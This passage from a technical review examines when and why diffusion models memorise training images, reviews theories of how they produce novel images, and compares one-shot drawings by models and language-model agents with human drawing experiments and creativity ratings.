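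They date the onset of memorisation to the step $\tau$ at which the test loss starts to diverge from the training loss. To compare runs, they rescaled the number of steps:

$$T = \tau \cdot \frac{N_{\min}}{N} \cdot \frac{B}{B_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\eta}{\eta_{\min}}$$

$N$ is the number of training images, $B$ the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate, and the subscript "min" marks the smallest value in the experiment. With this rescaling, the curves for different dataset sizes coincided up to the onset of memorisation, as did those for different batch sizes. Memorisation therefore starts after roughly the same number of passes through the data. If it starts at step 100,000 with 2,048 images and batches of 16, the model has seen each image about 780 times. With 16,384 images and the same batch size, that many passes would take 800,000 steps.

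| Change | Onset of memorisation | Best fidelity before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Sooner | Better |
| Larger batches | Sooner in steps, but after the same number of passes | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later than the rescaling predicts | Better |

More data improves both novelty and fidelity. A larger network improves fidelity but starts copying sooner, so the ratio of network size to dataset size cannot explain all the results in the table.

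The generated samples were about as far from the training images as from the test images throughout training, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. As with FID on held-out images, the training and test sets are too close together for the two distances to differ much. If the sets are 1 unit apart and the samples are 10 units from the training set, the samples must be between 9 and 11 units from the test set. Marion and Wu conclude that none of the standard metrics they tracked separated novelty from fidelity.

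The memorised fraction rose as copying began, but it does not measure image quality. The test loss also detected memorisation, but it is a poor measure of how good the images look.

Both distances fell, rose and fell again during training, whether the researchers measured them against the training or the test images. They had expected the distances to fall once, then rise when copying began. They could not explain the temporary rise, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. Anyone who compares models at a single training step could therefore underrate one whose distances have temporarily risen.

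### Why most models do not copy

Small networks copy their training data less, and Buchanan's group studied how much capacity copying requires. But Marion and Wu argue that the networks in standard use are large enough to memorise their data, so limited capacity can't be the main thing that prevents copying.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra capacity by training U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small grey photographs of faces. As the networks grew, the test error rose, fell a little, and settled above its earlier minimum, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it often falls to a new low after rising. This is probably because larger networks get closer to the optimum of their training loss, which is to copy the training images.

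The harm disappeared when the researchers stopped training each network at its lowest test loss. Test loss then fell steadily as networks grew, and a large network that stopped early beat every small one that trained to the end. FID still had a bump, which the researchers suspect would disappear if they used FID to decide when to stop.

Early stopping also explains why large commercial models rarely copy, even if nobody plans to stop early. According to earlier work described by Urfin and colleagues, good images appear after a training time that does not depend on dataset size, while copying starts after a time proportional to dataset size. Copying would therefore take almost 500,000 times as many training steps to begin with a billion images as with 2,048. Marion and Wu consider the question of why large models don't memorise largely resolved on these grounds.

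This argument applies to typical images but not to duplicates. If a photograph is in the training set 100 times, the model trains on it 100 times per pass and could start to copy it long before it copies other images. That would explain why Carlini and colleagues could extract copies from models whose output was mostly new.

Of Boutin's datasets, Omniglot has 29,460 training drawings and QuickDraw-FS has 275,000. The same scaling suggests that, with equal networks and batches, copying would start about nine times sooner on Omniglot.

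A high learning rate may help too, because the copying solution lies in a narrow valley of the loss where large steps cannot settle. But Marion and Wu found that a higher learning rate improved images long before training converged, which this theory does not cover.

### New images from old patches

The last account concerns the design of the network. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. These networks can only compute each pixel from a limited area around it (locality), and they must apply the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (equivariance).

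A network with these limits cannot learn the copying formula. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best it can do instead. For the pixel at position $u$, the best guess at its clean value is

$$\bar{x}_u = \sum_{q} q_c\,\frac{e^{w_q}}{\sum_{q'} e^{w_{q'}}}, \qquad w_q = -\frac{\|\alpha_t q - x_t^{(u)}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

This has the same form as the copying formula, but $q$ runs over every small patch of every training image instead of whole images. $x_t^{(u)}$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, and $q_c$ is the central pixel of $q$. As the noise falls, one patch gets nearly all the weight for each pixel, but the patches for distant pixels can come from different images.

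| Limits on the network | What it produces |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality | Mixtures of patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mixtures of patches in any position |

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each finished pixel must be black or white and match the majority of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre pixel. On an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, colouring the columns in pairs gives $2^{16}$, or 65,536, images that meet the condition, including the two training images. A nearest-neighbour test would count nearly all the others as new, although every pixel comes from a training patch.

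To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two images. They fitted only the patch size, which shrank as sampling went on. The median $r^2$, the share of the variation in one image that the other accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. This is strong evidence for the theory, because the formula predicts individual images and needs no training.

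The patch account is weaker for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image and are common in current models. For one such network, the median was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. That network's images often looked like the predicted mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still treats the patch account as a potential mechanism.

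The theory also explains a well-known fault, in which generated clothes have the wrong number of sleeves or legs. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one side of a shirt forms without information about the other. If each side had an even chance of getting a sleeve, independently of the other, half the shirts would have exactly one. Networks trained on pictures of clothes produced tops with three arms and trousers with three legs, and the theory's formula produced the same faults from the same noise.

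Recognizability should therefore fall most for categories that depend on how distant parts fit together. An E without its bottom bar is an F, so a network that draws the bottom of the letter without information about the top could easily turn one into the other. But a shirt with three sleeves would probably still be closer to the shirt exemplar than to the 19 others, so the classifier would label it a shirt.

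For a one-shot model, the exemplar should help hold the parts of a drawing together, because the network receives the matching patch of the exemplar at each position. This effect should weaken as the drawing differs more from the exemplar, which would produce a falling generalization curve like those of 2023. Nobody has tested whether this is why those curves fall.

### Drifting towards the training data

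The boundary between copying and generalising is less clear than the onset of memorisation suggests. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained models on non-overlapping sets of 1,024 face photographs. They gave the models the same starting noise and measured how much the resulting images differed.

Early in training, the images from different models became more alike, as expected if the models were learning about faces in general. They then began to diverge while the test loss was still falling. By the time it reached its minimum, the images differed markedly, and some closely resembled the nearest photograph in their own model's training set. The usual ratio test flagged less than 0.1% of samples at every stage.

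The researchers call this biased generalisation. It can happen because a small bias towards the training data raises the test loss only slightly. Suppose a noisy image could equally well have come from either of two originals, and the training set contains only the first. A model that gives the first a probability of 60% instead of 50% lowers its training loss on this image from 0.69 to 0.51. On unseen images, where each original is equally likely, its average loss rises only from 0.69 to 0.71. A slight improvement elsewhere offsets that increase, so the test loss keeps falling.

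Experiments on artificial sequences, where the correct answer could be computed exactly, confirmed the effect. The model was given sequences with added noise and had to restore them. At the lowest test loss, it recovered training sequences more often than unseen ones, while an earlier checkpoint recovered both equally often. The models first learned coarse patterns, for which they had plenty of data, and then approximated finer ones from too few examples. The phase of training with this bias toward training sequences was long with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000.

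So stopping at the lowest test loss prevents copies but does not make the samples independent of the training set. The researchers used few photographs, all small, and did not test large models. However, Kaiser and Kollmann, using a different method on ImageNet, also found that samples moved closer to the training images as quality improved.

### Which images a model copies first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, asked whether a model copies typical or unusual items first. They generated 20,000 different strings from a set of rules, using some rules far more often than others, and recorded when each training string first appeared in a model's output. Strings made of common parts appeared first. No string was in the training set twice, so removing duplicates is not enough to prevent early copying.

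Parts of strings were copied before whole strings. To measure this, the researchers compared how often a model's parts matched the training set, $P_{\text{model}}$, with how often a fair sampler's would, $P_{\text{fair}}$:

$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{fair}}}{1 - P_{\text{fair}}}$$

If 44% of the model's parts are in the training set and chance alone would give 30%, $\lambda$ is 0.2. The model behaves as though it copied a fifth of its parts from the training set and drew the rest independently of it.

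Around the time copying began, the models also produced too many common parts and too few rare ones, which the researchers call "slop". For photographs of faces, they used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each image was. Typical photographs again appeared in the output first, and the samples as a whole became more typical before the model memorised much. Stopping when the test loss started to rise usually avoided this phase, but only narrowly. Smaller networks stayed in it longer.

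*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that isolated training images are copied most. Its theory predicts copying, in the limit of many dimensions, where $P \cdot p(x)$ is below one. Here $P$ is the number of training images and $p(x)$ is the share of the true distribution near a point, so their product is the expected number of training images nearby. If a region holds one in 10,000 of all possible images, a training set of 1,000 will probably have none there, and a training image that does land there has no neighbours for the model to blend it with. A set of 100,000 would have about ten.

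The same model can therefore copy in sparse regions and produce new images in dense ones. On CIFAR-10, cars and trucks, which vary a lot, were copied more than aeroplanes and ships, which often share a blue background. In the face photographs, people with hats were copied more than people without. Part of this pattern could arise because the ratio test flags loose copies more readily in sparse regions. Unseen photographs showed almost no such pattern, which rules out a general effect of sparse regions but not the effect on loose copies.

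The two findings may be compatible because one is about when an image is first copied, and the other is about what share of the samples nearest to an image are copies. Suppose 200 samples land nearest to a typical photograph and 2% of them, or four, are copies. If only one sample lands nearest to an unusual photograph and has a 50% chance of being a copy, the expected number is 0.5 copies. The typical photograph would be copied first, but the unusual one would have the higher rate. The studies also define "typical" differently, one by common attributes and the other by many close neighbours. No experiment has compared the two measures on the same model.

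### Repeated images that match no training image

A model can also repeatedly generate images that aren't in its training data. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) compares diffusion models with associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recall the nearest one. When overloaded, these networks start to recall patterns that nobody stored, called spurious states.

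To find these in diffusion models, Pham's group generated four times as many samples as there were training images and sorted them by two distances:

- A sample close to a training image is memorised.
- A sample far from every training image but close to another sample is spurious.
- A sample far from both is generalised.

They repeated this for 38 training-set sizes on each of four datasets. As the sets grew, memorised samples became rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious ones were most common at intermediate sizes. One spurious sample, which the model produced repeatedly, was a shirt with one sleeve. The training set had shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

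The patch account would also allow a one-sleeved shirt, but it does not explain why the model keeps generating the same one. Pham and colleagues propose that the model has formed a new low point in its probability landscape, which many starting noises lead to. Their evidence is good for small datasets, but for Stable Diffusion they examined only a few hand-picked candidates.

### What would be visible on a generalization curve

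Some of these effects would change a curve of recognizability against originality, but none could be identified from the curve alone. The second column of the table is inferred from how the scores work, because nobody has plotted such curves during training.

| Effect | Likely change in the curve | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that don't fit together | Lower recognizability far from the exemplar, if the misfit changes the category | Human judgement of the drawings |
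| Too many typical features | Less originality and more recognizability | Comparing how often each feature appears in samples and in real drawings |
| Copies of isolated training drawings | Possibly better results at high originality | Searching for the nearest training drawing |
| Biased generalisation | Little or none | Training two models on separate data |
| Spurious states | None that stands out | Searching for the nearest other sample |

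A model that overproduces typical features would look much like one sampled with a higher guidance scale. The exemplar is a typical drawing, so more typical samples would tend to be closer to it and easier to classify.

Copying isolated drawings could even improve the curve. These drawings are unusual, so a copy may be far from the exemplar. People drew them, so a copy also has none of the broken strokes that lower a model's recognizability. A copy from a closely related training category could then count as both original and recognizable.

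Repeated samples would barely show in the curve, which counts 50 identical drawings as 50 separate successes or failures. The diversity score would fall if repeats were common enough. Biased generalisation is the hardest to detect, since the drawings could all be new, varied and recognizable. QuickDraw-FS has enough data to test for it directly. One could train two models, each on a different set of 250 drawings per training concept, give them the same exemplar and starting noise, and stop training when their drawings begin to diverge.

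## How models compare with people

People can change a drawing a lot and still leave it recognizable. *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022) provided much of the evidence for this, and Boutin's group cites its experiments when describing human drawings as both original and recognizable.

### The drawing experiments of 2022

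Seventeen people each saw eight invented shapes, one at a time, on a tablet. For each shape, they drew 12 new objects of the same category, for a total of 1,632 drawings. They were told not to copy. The researchers had made the shapes by hand, each from a main body with up to five parts, such as a spike or a twirl. None of the shapes resembled a real object, so participants couldn't rely on knowing how a familiar category, such as cats, varies.

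To check that the variations were more than clumsy copies, another 15 people drew three copies of each shape, as accurately as they could. Judges then saw the original shape with one copy and one variation, and chose which looked more like a copy. They picked the deliberate copy in 95% of 16,200 trials.

Another group rated how similar each variation was to its exemplar. The researchers chose 40 variations of each shape, covering the full range of similarity, and asked 15 new people to sort all 320 into the eight categories. These people chose the right category 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

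| Similarity of the variations to the exemplar | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 89% |
| Second quarter | 87% |
| Third quarter | 88% |
| Lowest quarter | 79% |

This is in effect a generalization curve in which people replace both critic networks. It is flat over most of its range and then drops. Each row is based on about 1,200 judgements, so the standard error is roughly one percentage point if the judgements are independent. The drop at the end is therefore probably real, but the differences between the other rows may be due to chance.

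The heights can't be compared with those of the 2023 human curve, because people here chose among only eight candidates with very different features, while the classifier chooses among 20. The researchers also picked variations whose similarity the raters agreed on, which may have favoured clear cases.

Some of the 17 people stayed close to the shape in all their drawings, while others went far from it. On average, later drawings were no further from the shape than early ones. A single point for "people" on a plot does not show these differences between individuals.

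### Why distinctive parts keep a drawing recognizable

Tiedemann and colleagues then examined what participants kept from each shape in their variations. When people marked matching parts, 71% of an exemplar's area had a counterpart in its own variations, compared with 18% in variations on other shapes. Participants often resized, stretched or turned the parts. Where more than two parts matched, their order was unchanged in 77% of cases. By a rough count, participants left a part out in 4% of cases and replaced one with something unrelated in 25%. Straight-edged shapes also led to straight-edged variations.

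Some parts mattered much more than others. Ten people marked the most distinctive parts of each shape, and they largely agreed. The researchers then altered the variations in two ways. In one set they replaced the most distinctive part with the most distinctive part of another category's exemplar. In the other they replaced an equally long stretch of the least distinctive outline with an undistinctive stretch from another exemplar. Fifteen new people sorted the results:

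| Change to the variation | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Undistinctive part swapped | 69% |
| Distinctive part swapped | 32% |

Bayes' rule explains why a distinctive part counts for so much. Suppose 90% of the variations on one shape have a twirl, and only 1% of the variations on each of the other seven do. If all eight categories are equally common, a drawing with a twirl belongs to the first one with probability

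$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 7 \times 0.01} \approx 93\%$$

A rounded base appears in 90% of the variations on the same shape but also in 60% of those on each of the others. The probability of identifying the shape from the base alone is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 4.2), or 18%, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who keeps the twirl can redraw the base freely, which mostly makes the drawing more original on the generalization curve with little loss of recognizability. Changing the twirl makes the drawing easier to confuse with the other shapes.

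The 2023 paper by Boutin and colleagues cites these experiments for the idea that altering non-discriminative features has little or no effect on recognizability. That is too strong, because swapping an undistinctive part raised errors from 14% to 31%. The swap is a harsh test, though, since people varying a shape wouldn't normally insert a piece of a different one. A more serious limit is that the experimenters designed the shapes and gave some of them conspicuous parts, which they acknowledge may be less common in natural objects.

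### Which parts matter to people and to models

If people rely on a few distinctive parts of a drawing, a model that draws like people might rely on the same parts. In 2023, Boutin and colleagues tested this with feature-importance maps, which show how much each part of a drawing matters.

The researchers collected the human maps through an online game. A player saw a drawing and its label, and painted over the parts that seemed most useful for recognizing it. The game showed those parts to a classifier, which had to name the object within five seconds. Players earned more points when the classifier succeeded sooner. The game used 250 drawings by the guided diffusion model, ten for each of 25 concepts. The 102 participants, mostly undergraduates, produced 1,050 maps, or about 42 per concept, and the researchers averaged them within each concept.

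The model's maps come from the same two score functions that guidance uses. Write $\delta_t^y$ for the score at step $t$ when the network receives the exemplar, and $\delta_t$ for the score when it receives a blank. The map for a drawing $x$ is

$$\phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| \frac{\delta_t^{y}}{\|\delta_t^{y}\|_2} - \frac{\delta_t}{\|\delta_t\|_2} \right|$$

The formula scales both scores to length one, takes the difference at each pixel and adds up the differences over all steps. In a two-pixel image with $\delta_t^y = (3, 4)$ and $\delta_t = (5, 0)$, the scaled scores are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The differences are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second pixel matters more. As with the human maps, the researchers averaged over ten drawings per concept.

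The model's maps were more diffuse than people's. For a cat's head, people marked the ears, while the model's map highlighted the whole outline. One exception was a golf club, where the model's map emphasized the head of the club and people marked the shaft as well. The 2023 comparison was done by eye.

In 2024 Boutin and colleagues put numbers on it for their latent diffusion models, using the same human maps. These models work on 128 numbers instead of pixels, so the researchers passed the score through the decoder:

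$$\phi(x,y) = \sum_{t} \left| J_t \, \nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid z_y) \right|$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy code, $z_y$ is the code of the exemplar, and $J_t$ describes how each pixel changes when the code changes. This formula doesn't subtract the unconditional score, so the 2024 maps can also include features common to all drawings. For this reason, they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 maps.

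The researchers computed the rank correlation between model and human maps for each of the 25 concepts. The model with the prototype-based regulariser had the highest correlation with the human maps, followed by the one with Barlow. Both had significantly higher correlations than the models with KL, classification and SimCLR regularisers, which did not differ significantly from one another. All five did better than a model with no regulariser. The researchers left vector quantisation out of the ranking because its maps were meaningless.

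Prototype-based and Barlow regularisers also brought the average drawings closest to people's. The same models did best on two different measurements, which is better evidence than either one alone.

To set a human baseline, the researchers split the participants at random into two groups and compared the groups' average maps, which correlated at 0.88. In the 2023 data, the maps of two people who had marked the same drawing correlated at only 0.47, after the researchers had removed outliers. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individuals, so the 0.88 describes agreement between groups.

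The human maps show which parts of a finished drawing are enough to recognize it, while the model's maps show where the exemplar influences a drawing as the model makes it. The game rewarded speed, which probably encouraged players to mark one or two small areas and stop. This could explain some of the difference between the sparse human maps and the diffuse model maps.

Chang Ortega and colleagues found in 2026 that networks with a mixed training objective match human perception best. This may be related to the prototype-based models of 2024, whose autoencoder is also trained with two aims, to rebuild drawings and to separate categories. The resemblance is loose, because the 2026 study did not test drawing.

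### Is the gap "almost closed"?

According to the 2024 abstract, the gap between people and machines in one-shot drawing "is almost closed". The main evidence is that the best model, which uses the prototype-based regulariser, is only 0.04 from people on a plot of recognizability against originality.

Each model in that plot is a single point, its average over all its drawings. Suppose people's drawings are 97% recognizable in the less original half and 93% in the more original half. A model that scores 100% and 90% has the same average of 95%. If its average originality also matches, its distance to people is zero, even though its drawings are less recognizable than people's in the more original half, which is harder to draw.

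In 2023, average scores hid a gap between models and people at high originality, which became visible only when the researchers plotted generalization curves. The appendix of the 2024 paper plots both scores against the weight of each regulariser, repeats the comparison on Omniglot and shows sample drawings. It has no curves sorted by originality, so the paper doesn't test its models at high originality, where the earlier ones failed.

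The distance of 0.04 is probably also too low, because it is the smallest found across many weights and the researchers computed no error bars for these points.

The results support a narrower claim, that the best model's drawings are on average about as original and recognizable as people's, according to the two critic networks. Possible bias in those networks could affect this comparison too. The paper's conclusion makes a more cautious claim than its abstract, that some regularisers narrow the gap between models and people.

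The appendix also includes an example from outside the experiments. The researchers gave DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, a picture of a self-balancing bike with one wheel and asked for variations. Several of the results lost the single wheel, the bike's most distinctive part. This is one prompt to an old model, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is today.

### What the human drawings represent

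A model can only be as human-like as the drawings that stand for people. The drawings in the two datasets came from tasks that differ from the one the models perform:

| Source of the drawings | What people saw | What they had to do | Drawings per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | The exemplar | Copy it accurately | 20 |
| QuickDraw-FS | A word | Draw it in under 20 seconds | 500 |
| Tiedemann and colleagues | The exemplar | Draw a new member of its category | 204 |

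On Omniglot, the human point reflects how much people's drawings vary when they are trying to copy a character faithfully. Matching it makes a model only about as original as a careful copyist, so a model whose drawings vary more looks less human by this comparison, even if every drawing is good.

In QuickDraw-FS, where the players never saw the exemplar, "human originality" is the distance between one player's sketch and a typical sketch of the same kind of object. This is a reasonable measure of how much sketches of an object vary, but it doesn't show how original people's sketches would be if they saw the exemplar and had time to think. The 20-second limit probably pushes people towards simple, standard drawings, which would make people look less original than they can be.

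Another problem with using these drawings as a target is that the models train on drawings from the same game, sorted by the same clustering method, so a model that reproduces the statistics of its training data well should land near the human point. Closeness to that point is then a sign of fidelity to the training data, and weaker evidence that the model varies an exemplar as a person would.

The 2022 drawings match the task better, because people saw an exemplar and had to vary it, but they cover only eight shapes. With ten bins, as in the 2023 method, each pooled bin would contain about 160 drawings, and the standard error at 90% recognizability would be about 2.4 points. That is small enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a three-point one. The shapes are also closed outlines with no meaning, unlike anything in QuickDraw-FS, so a model trained on sketches might do badly for reasons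 unrelated to creativity.

### Ratings by people

Other recent comparisons use human ratings of the drawings instead of critic networks. Two of these studies reached opposite conclusions about which drawings are more creative.

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) gave 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people. Participants looked at each shape for 45 seconds, listed the images it brought to mind, and drew one of them in up to two minutes. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, on the human drawings and had it draw from the same shapes. The prompt included a participant's idea, such as "whale" or "bridge", in one condition and asked only for a monochrome children's drawing in the other.

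In the final set, 255 people rated 1,000 images without knowing where they came from. Artists' drawings scored highest, and images made without a human idea scored lowest. Images based on human ideas scored 0.09 points below non-artists' drawings on the combined creativity score. That difference was not significant, but they scored significantly lower on the separate ratings of originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

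The ranking supports the claim that Stable Diffusion XL needed someone else's ideas, but the test almost guarantees that result. A prompt that names no subject and doesn't ask for anything original gives a text-to-image model very little guidance. Unlike the participants, the model also has no step in which it lists ideas and picks one. It is also an old model.

In *PainterBench*, a September 2026 study by Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 14 language-model agents decided for themselves what to draw from each starting shape. Each agent drew from 30 shapes, five times each, and the study compared the resulting 2,100 drawings with 300 by people. On ratings rescaled to 0–1, the agents averaged 0.56 for creativity and people averaged 0.41. For recognizability, the agents averaged 0.45 and people 0.53.

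The averages hide very different models, which range from small to the strongest available at the time. The last column gives the distance from a large collection of human drawings in the feature space of DINOv2, in standard deviations above the typical human drawing:

| Source of the drawings | Rated creativity | Rated recognizability | Distance from human drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.53 | – |
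| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.0 |

GPT-6 Astra and two Gemini models scored clearly higher than people on both creativity and recognizability. A fourth model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored much higher on creativity but only slightly higher on recognizability (0.55 against 0.53). The trade-off between the two ratings in the averages is therefore not a limit on what language-model agents can do.

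For at least one weaker model, low recognizability came from its choice of what to draw. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same shapes but named the object each should become, its recognizability rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Instructing it to draw something a viewer could identify had nearly the same effect. People received no such instruction, and their drawings were still more recognizable than the model's usual ones.

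The agents' starting shapes differed from those used for the 300 human drawings but followed the same design principles. This probably matters little, because the starting shape had almost no effect on how creative the agents' drawings seemed. Repetition is a bigger concern. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of its 150 drawings, Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in half of its drawings, and GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in 92 of its 150 titles. The raters judged each drawing separately, so a model's tenth snail could score as well as its first, and the originality score doesn't account for this repetition either.

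### Rated creativity is not the originality distance

The word "creative" refers to at least three measurements in these studies. Tiedemann and colleagues used it for how different a person's drawings looked from their exemplars. This is the closest to the originality score, except that people judged the distance. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender asked raters how creative the idea in a drawing was. Rondini and colleagues combined five ratings, including how much people liked the picture.

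The originality formula doesn't account for how much people like a picture, so their opinion of it can differ a lot from its distance to an exemplar. A scribble may be far from the exemplar and still seem worthless to everyone, while a witty drawing that changes one small detail may be close to the exemplar and get a high rating. In the 2025 study, a single factor accounted for 81.8% of the variation in people's ratings, so raters who called an image original mostly also liked it.

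The last column of the table allows a rough check, although it measures distance from human drawings in general because the task has no exemplar. Distance and rated creativity tend to rise together across all 14 models, and the rank correlation between the published figures works out at about 0.68. Neither measure can replace the other, though. Llama 4 Maverick's drawings are further from human ones than Claude Fable 5's, but raters found them less creative.

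Tiedemann and colleagues published their 2022 drawings and similarity ratings, which would allow a direct test of the originality score. They also suggested analysing the drawings with a network trained on sketches. If SimCLR distances ranked the 204 variations of each shape in roughly the same order as people did, this would validate the score against human judgments, which has not yet been done.
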